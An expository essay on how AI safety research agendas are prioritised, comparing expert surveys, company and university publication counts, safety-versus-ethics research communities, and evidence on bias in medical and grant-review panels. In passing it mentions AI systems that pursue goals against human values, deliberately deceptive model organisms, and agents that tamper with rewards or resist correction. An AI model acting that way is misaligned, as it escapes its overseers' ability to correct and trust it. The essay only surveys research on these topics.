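The Delphi study ranks risks, and a funder can't convert that ranking directly into a list of research problems. One of the 24 risks is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Much of what other lists divide into interpretability, oversight, training methods and so on is relevant to that one risk. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from it at about 17 per cent under business as usual and 9 per cent with pragmatic measures, but those figures don't help anyone choose between two projects that aim to reduce the risk.

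A severe risk may not call for technical research. No risk had a higher severity score than competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to release systems before they are safe. Regulation or an international agreement might reduce that pressure more than a new training method would.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel how tractable each risk was. They warn against inferring this from the difference between the two scenarios, such as the fall from 17 to 9 per cent for misalignment. A risk that starts higher has more room to fall, and some of the measures may already have been under way.

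One of the study's 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems, didn't fit the severity scale because none of its ten types of harm allowed for harm to an AI. Experts had to adapt the column on human rights and found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the topic out of their main figures and ask readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

### A workshop on AI security

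*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) reports a smaller exercise focused directly on priorities for action. Irregular, which sells AI security services, wrote the report with the research organisation RAND and other co-authors. The team interviewed senior experts to identify candidate priorities, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the most promising. More than 20 experts took part in all.

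The organisers published one top ten for importance, which was the average rating, and another for cost-effectiveness. The second combined importance with the effort required and how far others were already addressing the area. Considering others' work improves on the IAPS formula, because an important and tractable area may not need more money if it already has plenty. The organisers also merged closely related priorities, which is reasonable but affects how many places each subject can take in a list of ten.

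According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), the most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response. The most important ones tended to need government action or difficult technical work, such as making confidential computing (hardware that protects a model and its data while they are in use) widely available. This fits the IAPS results, in which seven people rated confidential computing 4.57 on average for importance but 3.43 for tractability.

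Irregular is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI security needs more attention, and some of the recommended work could become its business. This doesn't make the ranking wrong. The paper attributes the choice and order of priorities to the expert process, and RAND is a non-profit. But everyone involved came from AI security or a neighbouring field, so the exercise is better evidence about which security work to do first than about whether security should come before research on areas such as oversight.

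### Scores compared with drafted documents

Outsiders can check published scores in a way that they can't check a drafted text. O'Brien and colleagues describe a shortlist of 15 areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions. Two of the 15 fall short, with tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Exactly 15 areas in the full results do meet the rule, and the two missing from the shortlist are pluralistic value alignment (accommodating people with different values) and an area on transparency and communication protocols. The organisers seem to have taken the 15 highest scores and described them by a slightly different rule. The mistake is small, and readers can find it only because the organisers published the full results.

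Questionnaires still depend on a list of topics chosen in advance. IAPS respondents could score only the 105 areas listed. The Delphi panel used a taxonomy that Peter Slattery, one of the study's organisers, had compiled with colleagues from earlier frameworks. A drafted document is more flexible, because a participant in Singapore who noticed a missing topic could ask the writers to add it before publication.

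Both kinds of exercise also rely on people who agree to take part, and a high score doesn't make up for the absence of those who didn't. The problem of different people judging different areas is easier to reduce. The next survey could ask every respondent to rate the same five areas, taken from different categories, before rating their own. If the people who chose multi-agent systems gave high marks to everything, the organisers would see it and could adjust the ranking.

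## Laboratories, universities and separate research communities

Few members of the Delphi panel worked for frontier developers. The 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues lists no frontier developer among its authors' affiliations, though these companies train the models it covers. If people at companies and universities notice different problems, a list from either group will have gaps, and adding more authors from the same kind of institution won't fill them.

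### Who employed the authors of the 2024 survey

Of the 42 authors, 39 listed a university as their affiliation. Two of the others worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and one worked at Modulo Research, a small company.

Laboratory staff still had a chance to influence the list. Of the ten people who commented on its early outlines, at least two worked for frontier developers at the time: Sam Bowman at Anthropic and Nicholas Carlini at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, also at Google DeepMind, commented on the draft. The acknowledgements don't record what each person suggested.

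An affiliation also shows only where a researcher worked at one time. Tomasz Korbak appears under the University of Sussex, but the survey's bibliography lists him as a co-author of a 2024 paper on jailbreaking from Anthropic. Academics constantly move to company laboratories and back, as Strauss, Moure and colleagues observe in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). A list by academics may therefore include the opinions of people who have just left a company or are about to join one.

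Anwar and colleagues contrast their "diverse academic authors lineup" with the agendas that OpenAI published in 2022 and Anthropic in 2023. They say those agendas "lack diversity" and mostly cover the directions that each company already favours. This is probably true, but the comparison is slightly unfair, because a company publishes an agenda to explain what it plans to do and has little reason to include work that its staff don't intend to start. The survey offers students problems to choose from, so Anwar and colleagues could include a problem without promising to work on it.

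Companies also tend to get comments on their drafts from their own staff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it hopes to make very capable systems safe, thanks ten people by name "and many other researchers at Google DeepMind" for reading a draft. The paper distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (those that arise from many people and systems interacting), and concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The survey's challenges on groups of agents and on economic disruption would mostly count as structural. Colleagues can tell whether a plan is workable, but they are less likely than outsiders to object that it leaves out the labour market.

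### Eighty papers from three companies

Published papers show what a company's researchers did, which may differ from what the company planned in its agenda. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wrote it for IAPS, which later published the survey by O'Brien and colleagues.

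They searched the companies' websites and arXiv for technical research on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. A paper counted if the company had put it on its website or if the first author worked there. They found 80 papers and placed each in the best-fitting of 11 categories. They corrected the first version of the study because faulty code had left out some relevant papers.

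Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about mechanistic interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. These four categories accounted for 69 papers, and all four have obvious counterparts in the survey by Anwar and colleagues. The table shows subjects that one side or both left out.

| Subject | The 2024 survey | The three companies' papers |
|---|---|---|
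| Safety when several AI systems interact | One of the 18 challenges | None |
| Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors | One of the 18 challenges | No separate category |
| Trade-offs between safety and performance | One of the 18 challenges | No separate category |
| Effects on jobs, inequality and education | One of the 18 challenges | Outside the study's scope |
| Systems that are safe by design, for example through formal proofs | Left out deliberately | 2 papers |
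| Model organisms (simple models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them) | No heading | 1 paper |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned) | No heading | None |

Most of these differences are weak evidence about employers. The study's scope excluded economic effects, so it would have missed any papers the companies published on them. The survey covered only language models, which likewise ruled out provably safe systems. Delaney and colleagues also used the survey as one of their seven main sources when they drew up the 11 categories, so the categories weren't independent of it.

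Delaney and colleagues warn that the zero for interacting systems, which looks like the clearest difference, understates what companies were doing. DeepMind had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation. The search missed work like this because the title lacked the right keywords, the first author worked elsewhere, or DeepMind hadn't linked to it. The team also didn't describe itself in terms of safety. The companies were probably doing some work on the subject, but less than the survey's emphasis suggests it deserved.

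Neither column includes control. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that used the term in this sense, and it came mainly from Redwood Research. Academics and company staff both overlooked control at first, most likely because it was new.

### Commercial interest, access and beliefs about risk

Delaney and colleagues considered how each category of research could benefit a company by improving its reputation, helping it comply with regulation, or making its products more useful. Research on human feedback is useful to companies because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult customers. Companies have much less to gain from research on model organisms. A paper about a deliberately deceptive model might alarm the public and encourage new rules, and if the company's product later caused an accident, the paper could help show that the company had known about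 the danger. There were 31 papers on human feedback and one on model organisms, as these incentives would lead one to expect.

But Anthropic researchers pioneered the work on model organisms, which we wouldn't predict from commercial interest. Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of their analysis because they were unsure how those values would affect the choice of topic, although reducing large-scale risk was an important motive in the founding of all three companies. That is reasonable, but it means we can't learn from their study whether researchers chose human feedback because it sells or because they thought it would make AI safer.

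Strauss and colleagues compared research from companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They then used a keyword search and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

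By this count, safety and reliability made up about 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities. Strauss and colleagues are most worried about what happens after release. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas, including hospitals and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and found that these areas accounted for only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers.

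Companies published fewer papers overall, so the table below also converts the counts into rates.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
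| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate and about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. This pattern fits commercial interest quite well. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a legal case and may stop paying for the service, but a customer who uses a chatbot to write propaganda usually gets what they asked for, and other people bear the harm. Commercial interest fits less well elsewhere, because companies and universities published at about the same low rate in the category covering persuasion, flattery and addiction. None of the papers in that category dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots, even though both had already come up in lawsuits.

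The counts are rough. The medical keywords would match a paper about summarising notes for clinicians even if it had nothing to do with safety, and only about a quarter of the medical papers were safety research. The main classification allowed each paper only one category, so several company papers on flattery were filed under alignment, and Strauss and colleagues searched for them separately. Different parts of the paper also name different OpenAI models for the classification. With 8 or 9 company papers in an area, a few mistakes could change the ratio a lot.

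Companies hold the logs of what users ask and how the model replies, as well as their own records of safety incidents. If access to models and data determined what people studied, companies should publish much more than universities about what happens after release, but they publish slightly less. Lack of access could still explain why universities do so little of this work. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers structured access to such data, and their findings support that request better if lack of access is the obstacle.

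Access to computing power doesn't explain the 2024 survey very well either. Anwar and colleagues wanted to encourage academics with small budgets, but one of their challenges is about the effects of making models larger, and another is about how the first and most expensive stage of training produces misaligned models. Researchers can study parts of both on small models, but an author who wanted only problems that fit a university budget would be unlikely to choose them.

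Beliefs about risk are the hardest explanation to test. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of deployed products partly on commerce and partly on what they call "x-risk" ideology, the idea that the greatest danger is a future system powerful enough to threaten humanity. Someone who believes this will study the model itself and pay less attention to the product around it. Strauss and colleagues say the idea spread from companies into universities through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. If so, comparing companies with universities is a poor way to measure its effect, because people in both hold it.

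Strauss and colleagues note that OpenAI's early papers examined the effects of released models and that its focus later shifted. Concern about extreme risks can't easily explain the change by itself, because it had been part of the company since its founding. OpenAI had gained a very popular product in the meantime, but its staff had also changed, so the timing is only weak evidence that the product contributed to the shift.

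A better test would compare companies that sell similar products but disagree about extreme risks. The sample includes Meta and Microsoft, neither of which was founded to prevent an AI catastrophe. But it has only 64 papers' worth of work from Meta, partly because Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from its website by hand. For now, commercial interest is the best supported of the three explanations, mainly because of the figures on accuracy and misinformation, but it leaves a lot unexplained.

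Company research can also influence a list written only by academics. The company papers in the sample averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the university papers, so a professor who starts an outline from the best-known papers will read a lot of company work. These averages depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues found that their data seemed to omit one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

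### What unpublished work does to the counts

Companies may decide not to publish research because it would help a competitor, has implications for national security, or is a nuisance to write up, according to Delaney and colleagues. These reasons apply more to some subjects than others. A paper on interpretability reveals little sensitive information, whereas a detailed account of how a company blocks jailbreaks could help people get round its defences.

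This can make the shares misleading. Suppose a company does 20 projects on interpretability and 20 on blocking jailbreaks, but publishes 16 of the interpretability projects and only 4 of the others. An outsider would count four times as much work on interpretability. Interpretability was the second-largest category in the IAPS study, and readers cannot tell from the papers how much of its lead over robustness comes from selective publication.

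Secrecy can also make a company look more devoted to safety than it is. If a company produces 100 safety papers and 900 others, then keeps half of the others secret because they would help its rivals, safety's share of its published work rises from 10 per cent to 18 per cent without any new safety research. The gap between 16 per cent for companies and 12 per cent for universities is small enough that this kind of secrecy could explain it.

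Trends have the same problem. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. They cite reporting that the company may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and suspect that its move from pure research towards building Gemini also contributed. A fall in papers on some safety topic could mean that researchers lost interest in it or that the findings became valuable enough to keep secret.

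Delaney and colleagues tried to correct for this by analysing incentives as well as counting papers. They concluded that companies were unlikely to do much more work on multi-agent safety, model organisms or safety by design, so these areas might need money from governments and philanthropists. Analysing incentives is better than assuming that companies neglect whatever they don't publish on, but it is still an educated guess about what happens inside three companies. Each company could easily provide better evidence by publishing how many staff work on each subject, which would reveal no technical secrets.

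The definition of safety also changes the totals. Delaney and colleagues found 80 company papers over 31 months. Strauss and colleagues found 383 over 63 months, but they covered five companies instead of three and counted everything from privacy to policy. Both totals are reasonable measures of how much safety research companies publish, but they give very different impressions of the field.

### Safety research that alignment lists rarely include

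Many people work on AI safety without calling it alignment. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed this literature in *AI Safety for Everyone* because they thought public discussion had come to treat AI safety as being about human extinction. They feared this would drive away researchers who care about safety but doubt predictions of extinction.

They searched two large databases of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term such as "machine learning" with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This gave 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and following the links to related work. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383.

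The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers (errors and unusual cases in the data), for example by building a classifier that still works when some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the papers that directly discussed existential risk, along with work on agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of existing safety engineering for systems such as aircraft and power stations.

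The search terms helped to produce that result. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, so including the word was bound to bring in many papers on noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive, but they also left out the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and included preprints only when links from the influential papers led to them. They acknowledge that research on extreme risks often appears on those forums and in preprints.

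The choice of categories also affects the counts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put papers on misaligned goals, and on the mesa-optimisation that worries many alignment researchers, under "lack of control enforcement" instead of undesirable behaviour. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, therefore leaves out some work relevant to catastrophe. They built their eight types of risk on an earlier scheme from DeepMind, so even a review meant to broaden the field has headings that come partly from a laboratory.

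A stronger conclusion from the review is that the recent lists barely mention the work of established groups in areas such as the safe control of robots. The 2024 survey excluded robots, even though one of its advisers, Kasirzadeh, wanted a broader view of the field.

The search also ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the recent growth in safety research at the main AI conferences.

### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

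AI ethics researchers usually study harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination, and who should be held responsible for them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often ethics researchers write papers with safety researchers. Contact between the two groups affects problem lists because organisers often recruit people they know. If the groups rarely meet, an organiser from one will seldom think of inviting the other.

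The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a check with a language model to narrow them to 6,442. Papers that matched only safety keywords were classed as "pure" safety, and those that matched only ethics keywords as "pure" ethics. Another 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed. The study labelled authors the same way by combining their papers' scores, then analysed the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

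Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one community, but their published figures suggest that this leaves out people with a mixed record, who make up a large part of the network. They also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and that 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' collaborations were with other ethics authors. If there were 100 links between the two groups, these percentages would imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, would stay within one group. This matches the main finding exactly without counting anyone with a mixed record, and the other rows of the same table fit this reading too.

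But 2,328 of the 4,564 regular authors, or 51 per cent, had published something that touches both safety and ethics, so it would be wrong to say that four out of five collaborations in the whole field stay within one community. The separation is real among the authors who stuck to one subject. With 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, random pairing would put only about half of the links within a community.

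The mixed label probably exaggerates how many people cross over, because an author with nine papers on jailbreaks and one that happens to match an ethics keyword counts as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also found that 5 per cent of papers provided more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within a community rose to 90.7 per cent. A fairly small number of people seem to provide much of the connection between the two sides, and an organiser who wanted a broader panel could begin by inviting them.

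The study has other limits. It used conference papers and excluded preprints, partly because they haven't passed peer review. It therefore misses much of what companies publish on their own websites. Roytburg and Miller also studied co-authorship instead of citations, so two groups that read each other's work but never wrote together would look separate.

### Separate communities may study separate problems

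Someone could defend the division between safety and ethics research as ordinary specialization. Heart surgeons and skin specialists seldom write papers together, and few patients are harmed by this. Detecting deception in a model takes different skills from finding out whether hiring software rejects women, so making the two groups of researchers collaborate might waste their time.

Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the communities apart. Critics of safety research say it diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Critics of ethics research say its demands for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Roytburg and Miller don't try to settle the dispute, but they think the approaches complement each other. They point out that both communities study why models are hard to understand, one under the name of interpretability and the other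 under transparency. Working separately on a shared problem like this could lead them to duplicate work or miss a useful method.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides evidence on what each community studies. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety can't succeed while it ignores racism against Black people. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They set out in advance which results would count against their argument.

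Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The conferences also grew, so about 1,290 of the 2,182 safety papers are from 2025. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none made it a central subject.

The last of these results follows largely from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, including discrimination, and safety as research on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Each paper could have only one label, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would almost always count as ethics. They acknowledge this and call the definitions a design choice. A more informative result is that only three of the 254 race-focused papers in the whole collection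 described the harm in the language of safety. The models also read only abstracts, so a safety paper that tested for racial bias in a later section might not appear.

These figures mostly support the reply that the two communities study separate problems, but they don't show that every problem is studied by one or the other. Silva and Oduro point to harm that safety measures cause. Suppose a filter meant to block threats also blocks many harmless messages in African American English. The safety team may consider the filter a success because it stops nearly all the threats, while an ethics researcher outside the company can't examine how it works. Each community could reasonably expect the other to deal with the problem, and then neither would list it.

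Company policies divide the subject in a similar way. Silva and Oduro found that developers' frameworks for when to take extra precautions mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Two exceptions are Nvidia's, which includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Both companies sell mainly to other businesses, whose customers and job applicants can sue over discrimination. Commercial interest may therefore explain why these two frameworks include it, though neither company's motives are public.

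The survey by Anwar and colleagues suggests that recruiting more widely can help. Their advisers included a law professor and a philosopher, and the challenges they list include bias, the choice of whose values a model should follow, and the economic effects of AI. But invitations alone may not be enough. The IAPS questionnaire lost its fairness and ethics categories because they received too few ratings.

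### Countries and languages

The five counts in this section can't show much about researchers outside North America and Europe. Strauss and colleagues chose six US universities and five American-owned companies. Delaney and colleagues studied three of the same companies. Neither sample includes a Chinese developer, although employees of Alibaba and Huawei took part in the second Singapore meeting.

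The 2024 survey has a similar gap. Of its 42 authors, 41 worked at institutions in North America or Europe, and the other, Zhaowei Zhang, was at Peking University. This may partly explain the geographic bias that Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. With no authors based in India, Africa or Latin America, they would have had to learn about most of the world's concerns from published papers.

Those papers would mostly have been in English. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used English search terms, and the conferences in the two studies of safety and ethics publish in English. A paper in Chinese or Portuguese could appear in the databases that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched if its abstract had been translated, but it could not appear in the conference samples. To measure how much the lists miss, researchers would have to search Chinese, Japanese or Spanish collections using local researchers' terms, then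 count the problems described there that are missing from the English lists.

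## What other fields have learned about choosing a panel

Searching in Chinese or Spanish would reveal problems that the English lists miss, but it wouldn't show whether a different panel would have included them. To test that directly, researchers could draw two panels from the same pool by different rules, give both the same instructions, and compare their lists. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on alignment problems. The evidence is better in medicine and research funding, where researchers have varied or measured the membership of expert panels since about 1990.

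### Doctors who rate their own procedure

Much of the medical evidence comes from a method that RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed in the 1980s. Nine experts receive a long list of "indications", or types of patient who might have a treatment. Each expert privately rates from 1 to 9 how appropriate the treatment would be for each type. The panel then meets to discuss the ratings, and everyone privately rates the list again. The panel doesn't have to reach consensus, as *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* explains, but the organisers measure how much there is.

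Coulter, Adams and Shekelle (1995), in *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels*, compared two of these panels, which met in 1990 and 1991 to rate spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel had only chiropractors, who perform manipulation for a living, and the other had both chiropractors and medical doctors. Both panels rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more likely than the mixed panel to rate an indication appropriate.

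Paul Shekelle, who led the project, reported the mixed panel's results in a talk published by Dynamic Chiropractic, *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*. The panel rated 7 per cent of 1,550 indications appropriate, 60 per cent inappropriate and 33 per cent equivocal. The all-chiropractic panel rated a slightly different list of 1,570 indications, according to *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992).

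The mixed panel's nine members included three chiropractors and a family doctor trained in manipulation, so at least four had a professional connection to the treatment. A panel without such members might have differed more from the panel of chiropractors. But with only nine people on each panel, a few unusual individuals may have produced part of the difference.

The two professions may also have been answering different questions. Shekelle noted that the organisers hadn't specified what manipulation should be compared with. One panellist might have compared it with bed rest and painkillers, and another with surgery. Rating the importance of an alignment problem raises the same difficulty, because the answer depends on what other research the rater expects to happen anyway.

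Shekelle also warned that the 7 per cent figure is a share of indications, not of patients. He guessed that the average chiropractor sees many more patients with uncomplicated recent back pain, for which the panel generally approved of manipulation, than patients with cauda equina syndrome, a serious nerve condition for which it did not, though he said nobody had accurate figures. A count of alignment problems likewise doesn't show how often each one arises.

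Leape and colleagues had reported a similar effect in 1992 for carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes. A panel of surgeons rated the operation appropriate more often than a panel of mixed specialties did. The difference may reflect the surgeons' bias, their knowledge, or both. Halm, Chassin and colleagues recall in *Revisiting the appropriateness of carotid endarterectomy* that in the 1980s the operation had not been proven to work, and that a third of cases were reported to be inappropriate. Randomised trials later showed a large benefit for patients with severe narrowing and symptoms, and the national rate of the operation doubled. The surgeons were right to favour the operation for some patients, but comparing the two panels could not have shown this.

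The general pattern has held up fairly well. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus development methods* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) examined 22 studies that compared participants within groups and 30 that compared groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it more favourably than those who don't. People whose work was subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company's employees rating research on how to audit that company.

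Hutchings and Raine found no clear pattern in the differences between countries and, apart from specialty, little general evidence about which characteristics of participants matter. This suggests that inviting people from ten countries who all work on the same technique may produce less varied answers than inviting people from one country who work in ten specialties. But the comparison with AI is weak here, because governments compete over AI as they don't over back pain, so nationality could matter more.

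### Grant reviewers close to the work

Two studies of research funding tried to separate bias from knowledge, and they seem to disagree about the direction of the bias.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examines peer review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications. Li concluded that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Her 2013 draft explains her method, but its estimates may differ from the published ones.

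Li linked nearly 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so simply comparing applicants who had close reviewers with those who didn't would have been misleading. Each committee has temporary members and permanent ones, who serve for four years and have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Each additional permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

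Li measured the quality of an application by counting citations to articles the applicant published on the same subject soon after the review. This worked for rejected applications too, because NIH applicants had often nearly finished the research they proposed. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports that committees with close reviewers were better at picking the applications that later earned more citations. Li estimated that excluding those reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent. Citations are an imperfect measure, since people in a popular area have more colleagues to cite them, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a panel of neutral outsiders would choose better.

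Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment at a US medical school in which 142 researchers judged 150 short proposals about endocrine-related disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant evaluators. That is a large difference, since the standard deviation of the scores was 1.7 after adjusting for generous evaluators and strong proposals.

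| | Li | Boudreau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's identity | Known to reviewers | Hidden |
| Contact between reviewers | They discussed most applications before voting | None |
| What counted as close | The reviewer had cited the applicant | The proposal resembled the evaluator's own field |
| Effect of closeness | Better chance of funding | Lower scores |

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists gave lower scores because they noticed more faults, and argue that the pattern doesn't fit self-interest. They also found signs that specialists ranked proposals more meaningfully than larger groups of less expert evaluators did, particularly among the best proposals. Both studies found that people close to the work have information that others lack.

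The differences in the table could explain why the bias went in opposite directions. An NIH reviewer who had cited an applicant knew who the applicant was, probably thought well of that person's work, and could argue for the application in front of the committee. An evaluator in the experiment saw only an anonymous idea and had nobody to persuade. A scientist could easily be harsh about a colleague's method on paper and still want the field to get more money.

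### What this means for self-rating

In questionnaires such as the IAPS survey, specialists score whole research areas. That seems closer to Li's setting, because a specialist who scores their own area low is recommending less money for people like themselves. But knowing an area's faults can also lead specialists to score it lower. A researcher who has spent three years on an interpretability method knows where it fails, while an outsider may have read only the abstract.

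The two studies therefore give no single correction for self-rating. Subtracting half a point from every specialist's score would penalise those who already rate their own work harshly. Half a point is about the effect Boudreau and colleagues found, after converting 1.1 points on their scale to the IAPS survey's five-point scale. Subtracting it from the importance rating of the survey's first-ranked area would leave that area almost level with the fifth.

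If Li is right, excluding specialists would also be a mistake, because the panel would lose their knowledge. It would be better to use specialists and outsiders for different decisions. Suppose specialists in one area rate its three open problems 4.8, 4.3 and 3.8, each half a point too high. The order is still correct, and the error matters only when somebody compares them with problems from another area, whose raters may have been stricter. Specialists could therefore rank the problems within each area, while a panel drawn from several areas compares the areas.

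This division won't help if specialists overrate some problems more than others, such as the ones they work on. Organisers could check for this by asking respondents what they work on, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested, but they would need more raters per area than the IAPS survey had.

In an interview for Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li pointed out a longer-term harm of bias. A researcher who expects reviewers to dislike her field may put less effort into her research and her application. Her work then looks weaker, which seems to justify the reviewers' low opinion. An alignment researcher whose problem never appears on a list of open problems has the same reason to give up on it.

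### Novel ideas and stubborn scores

In the medical school experiment, a little novelty helped a proposal, but highly novel proposals also got lower scores. The penalty was about as large as the one for closeness to the evaluator's own expertise. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average. If the penalty is a bias, though, it would be particularly damaging to a list of open problems, because readers are least likely to know about the newest problems already.

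Showing panellists one another's opinions may not fix this. In a field experiment, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested how 247 faculty members at seven US medical schools responded to other people's judgments while reviewing research proposals. Their earlier working paper, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), reports that very highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24 per cent less often than others, and that women changed theirs 13 per cent more often than men. It also reports that very low scores seldom went up.

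The reviewers in that study were anonymous to one another, so fear of a famous colleague can't explain the difference. Even on an anonymous panel, the average rating moves towards the members who refuse to change theirs. Suppose eight panellists rate a problem 4 and two highly cited ones rate it 2, for an average of 3.6. If the eight then move their ratings halfway to the average and the two keep theirs, the new average is 3.44. The problem has lost support without anyone offering a reason against it. Repeated rounds of voting, as in a Delphi study, could lower the rating of any problem that a few confident people dislike in the same way.

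Whose opinions participants see also matters. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) studied patients and health professionals who were choosing which outcomes to measure in trials of two types of surgery, and what to tell patients before a third. Participants rated each item from 1 to 9. Before the second round, the organisers randomly assigned them to see either only their own group's scores or both groups' scores, listed separately.

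The two types of feedback led people to change their scores about equally often and by about the same amount. But between 3 and 22 per cent of the items were kept under one type of feedback and not the other. Some of this was probably chance. An item was kept if at least 70 per cent of a group gave it a high score and few gave it a low one. In the smallest group, which had 33 people, 24 high scores would keep an item and 23 would remove it. The better-supported finding is that, in all three trials, patients and professionals agreed more often when they saw each other's scores.

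The trials also show that the effect of adding a new group depends on the subject. Before any feedback, patients and professionals shared nine of their ten most important items for breast reconstruction, but only five for bowel cancer surgery and four for oesophageal cancer. An organiser who had tested only breast reconstruction might have decided that the panel didn't need patients.

Briefing experts about an absent group may be a poor substitute for inviting its members. *The impact of patient preferences and costs* describes panels that rated spinal treatments again after presentations on what patients wanted and what the treatments cost. For manipulation of chronic back pain where patients had no other adequate conservative care, the panel agreed on 79 of 450 indications when members rated them at home. Agreement rose to 177 at the meeting for reasons unrelated to the presentations, and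 was still 177 after them. The panel may already have known the information, or it may not have mattered to those ratings.

### Open submission and repeated voting

Ecologists have developed a procedure for collecting questions before anyone fixes the headings. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2011) describe it in *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues in science and policy*. The organisers recruit participants from research, government and conservation groups, and these participants ask their colleagues for questions. The participants vote by email to shorten the list, then meet to discuss, reword and merge the questions, and vote again until they reach the final number.

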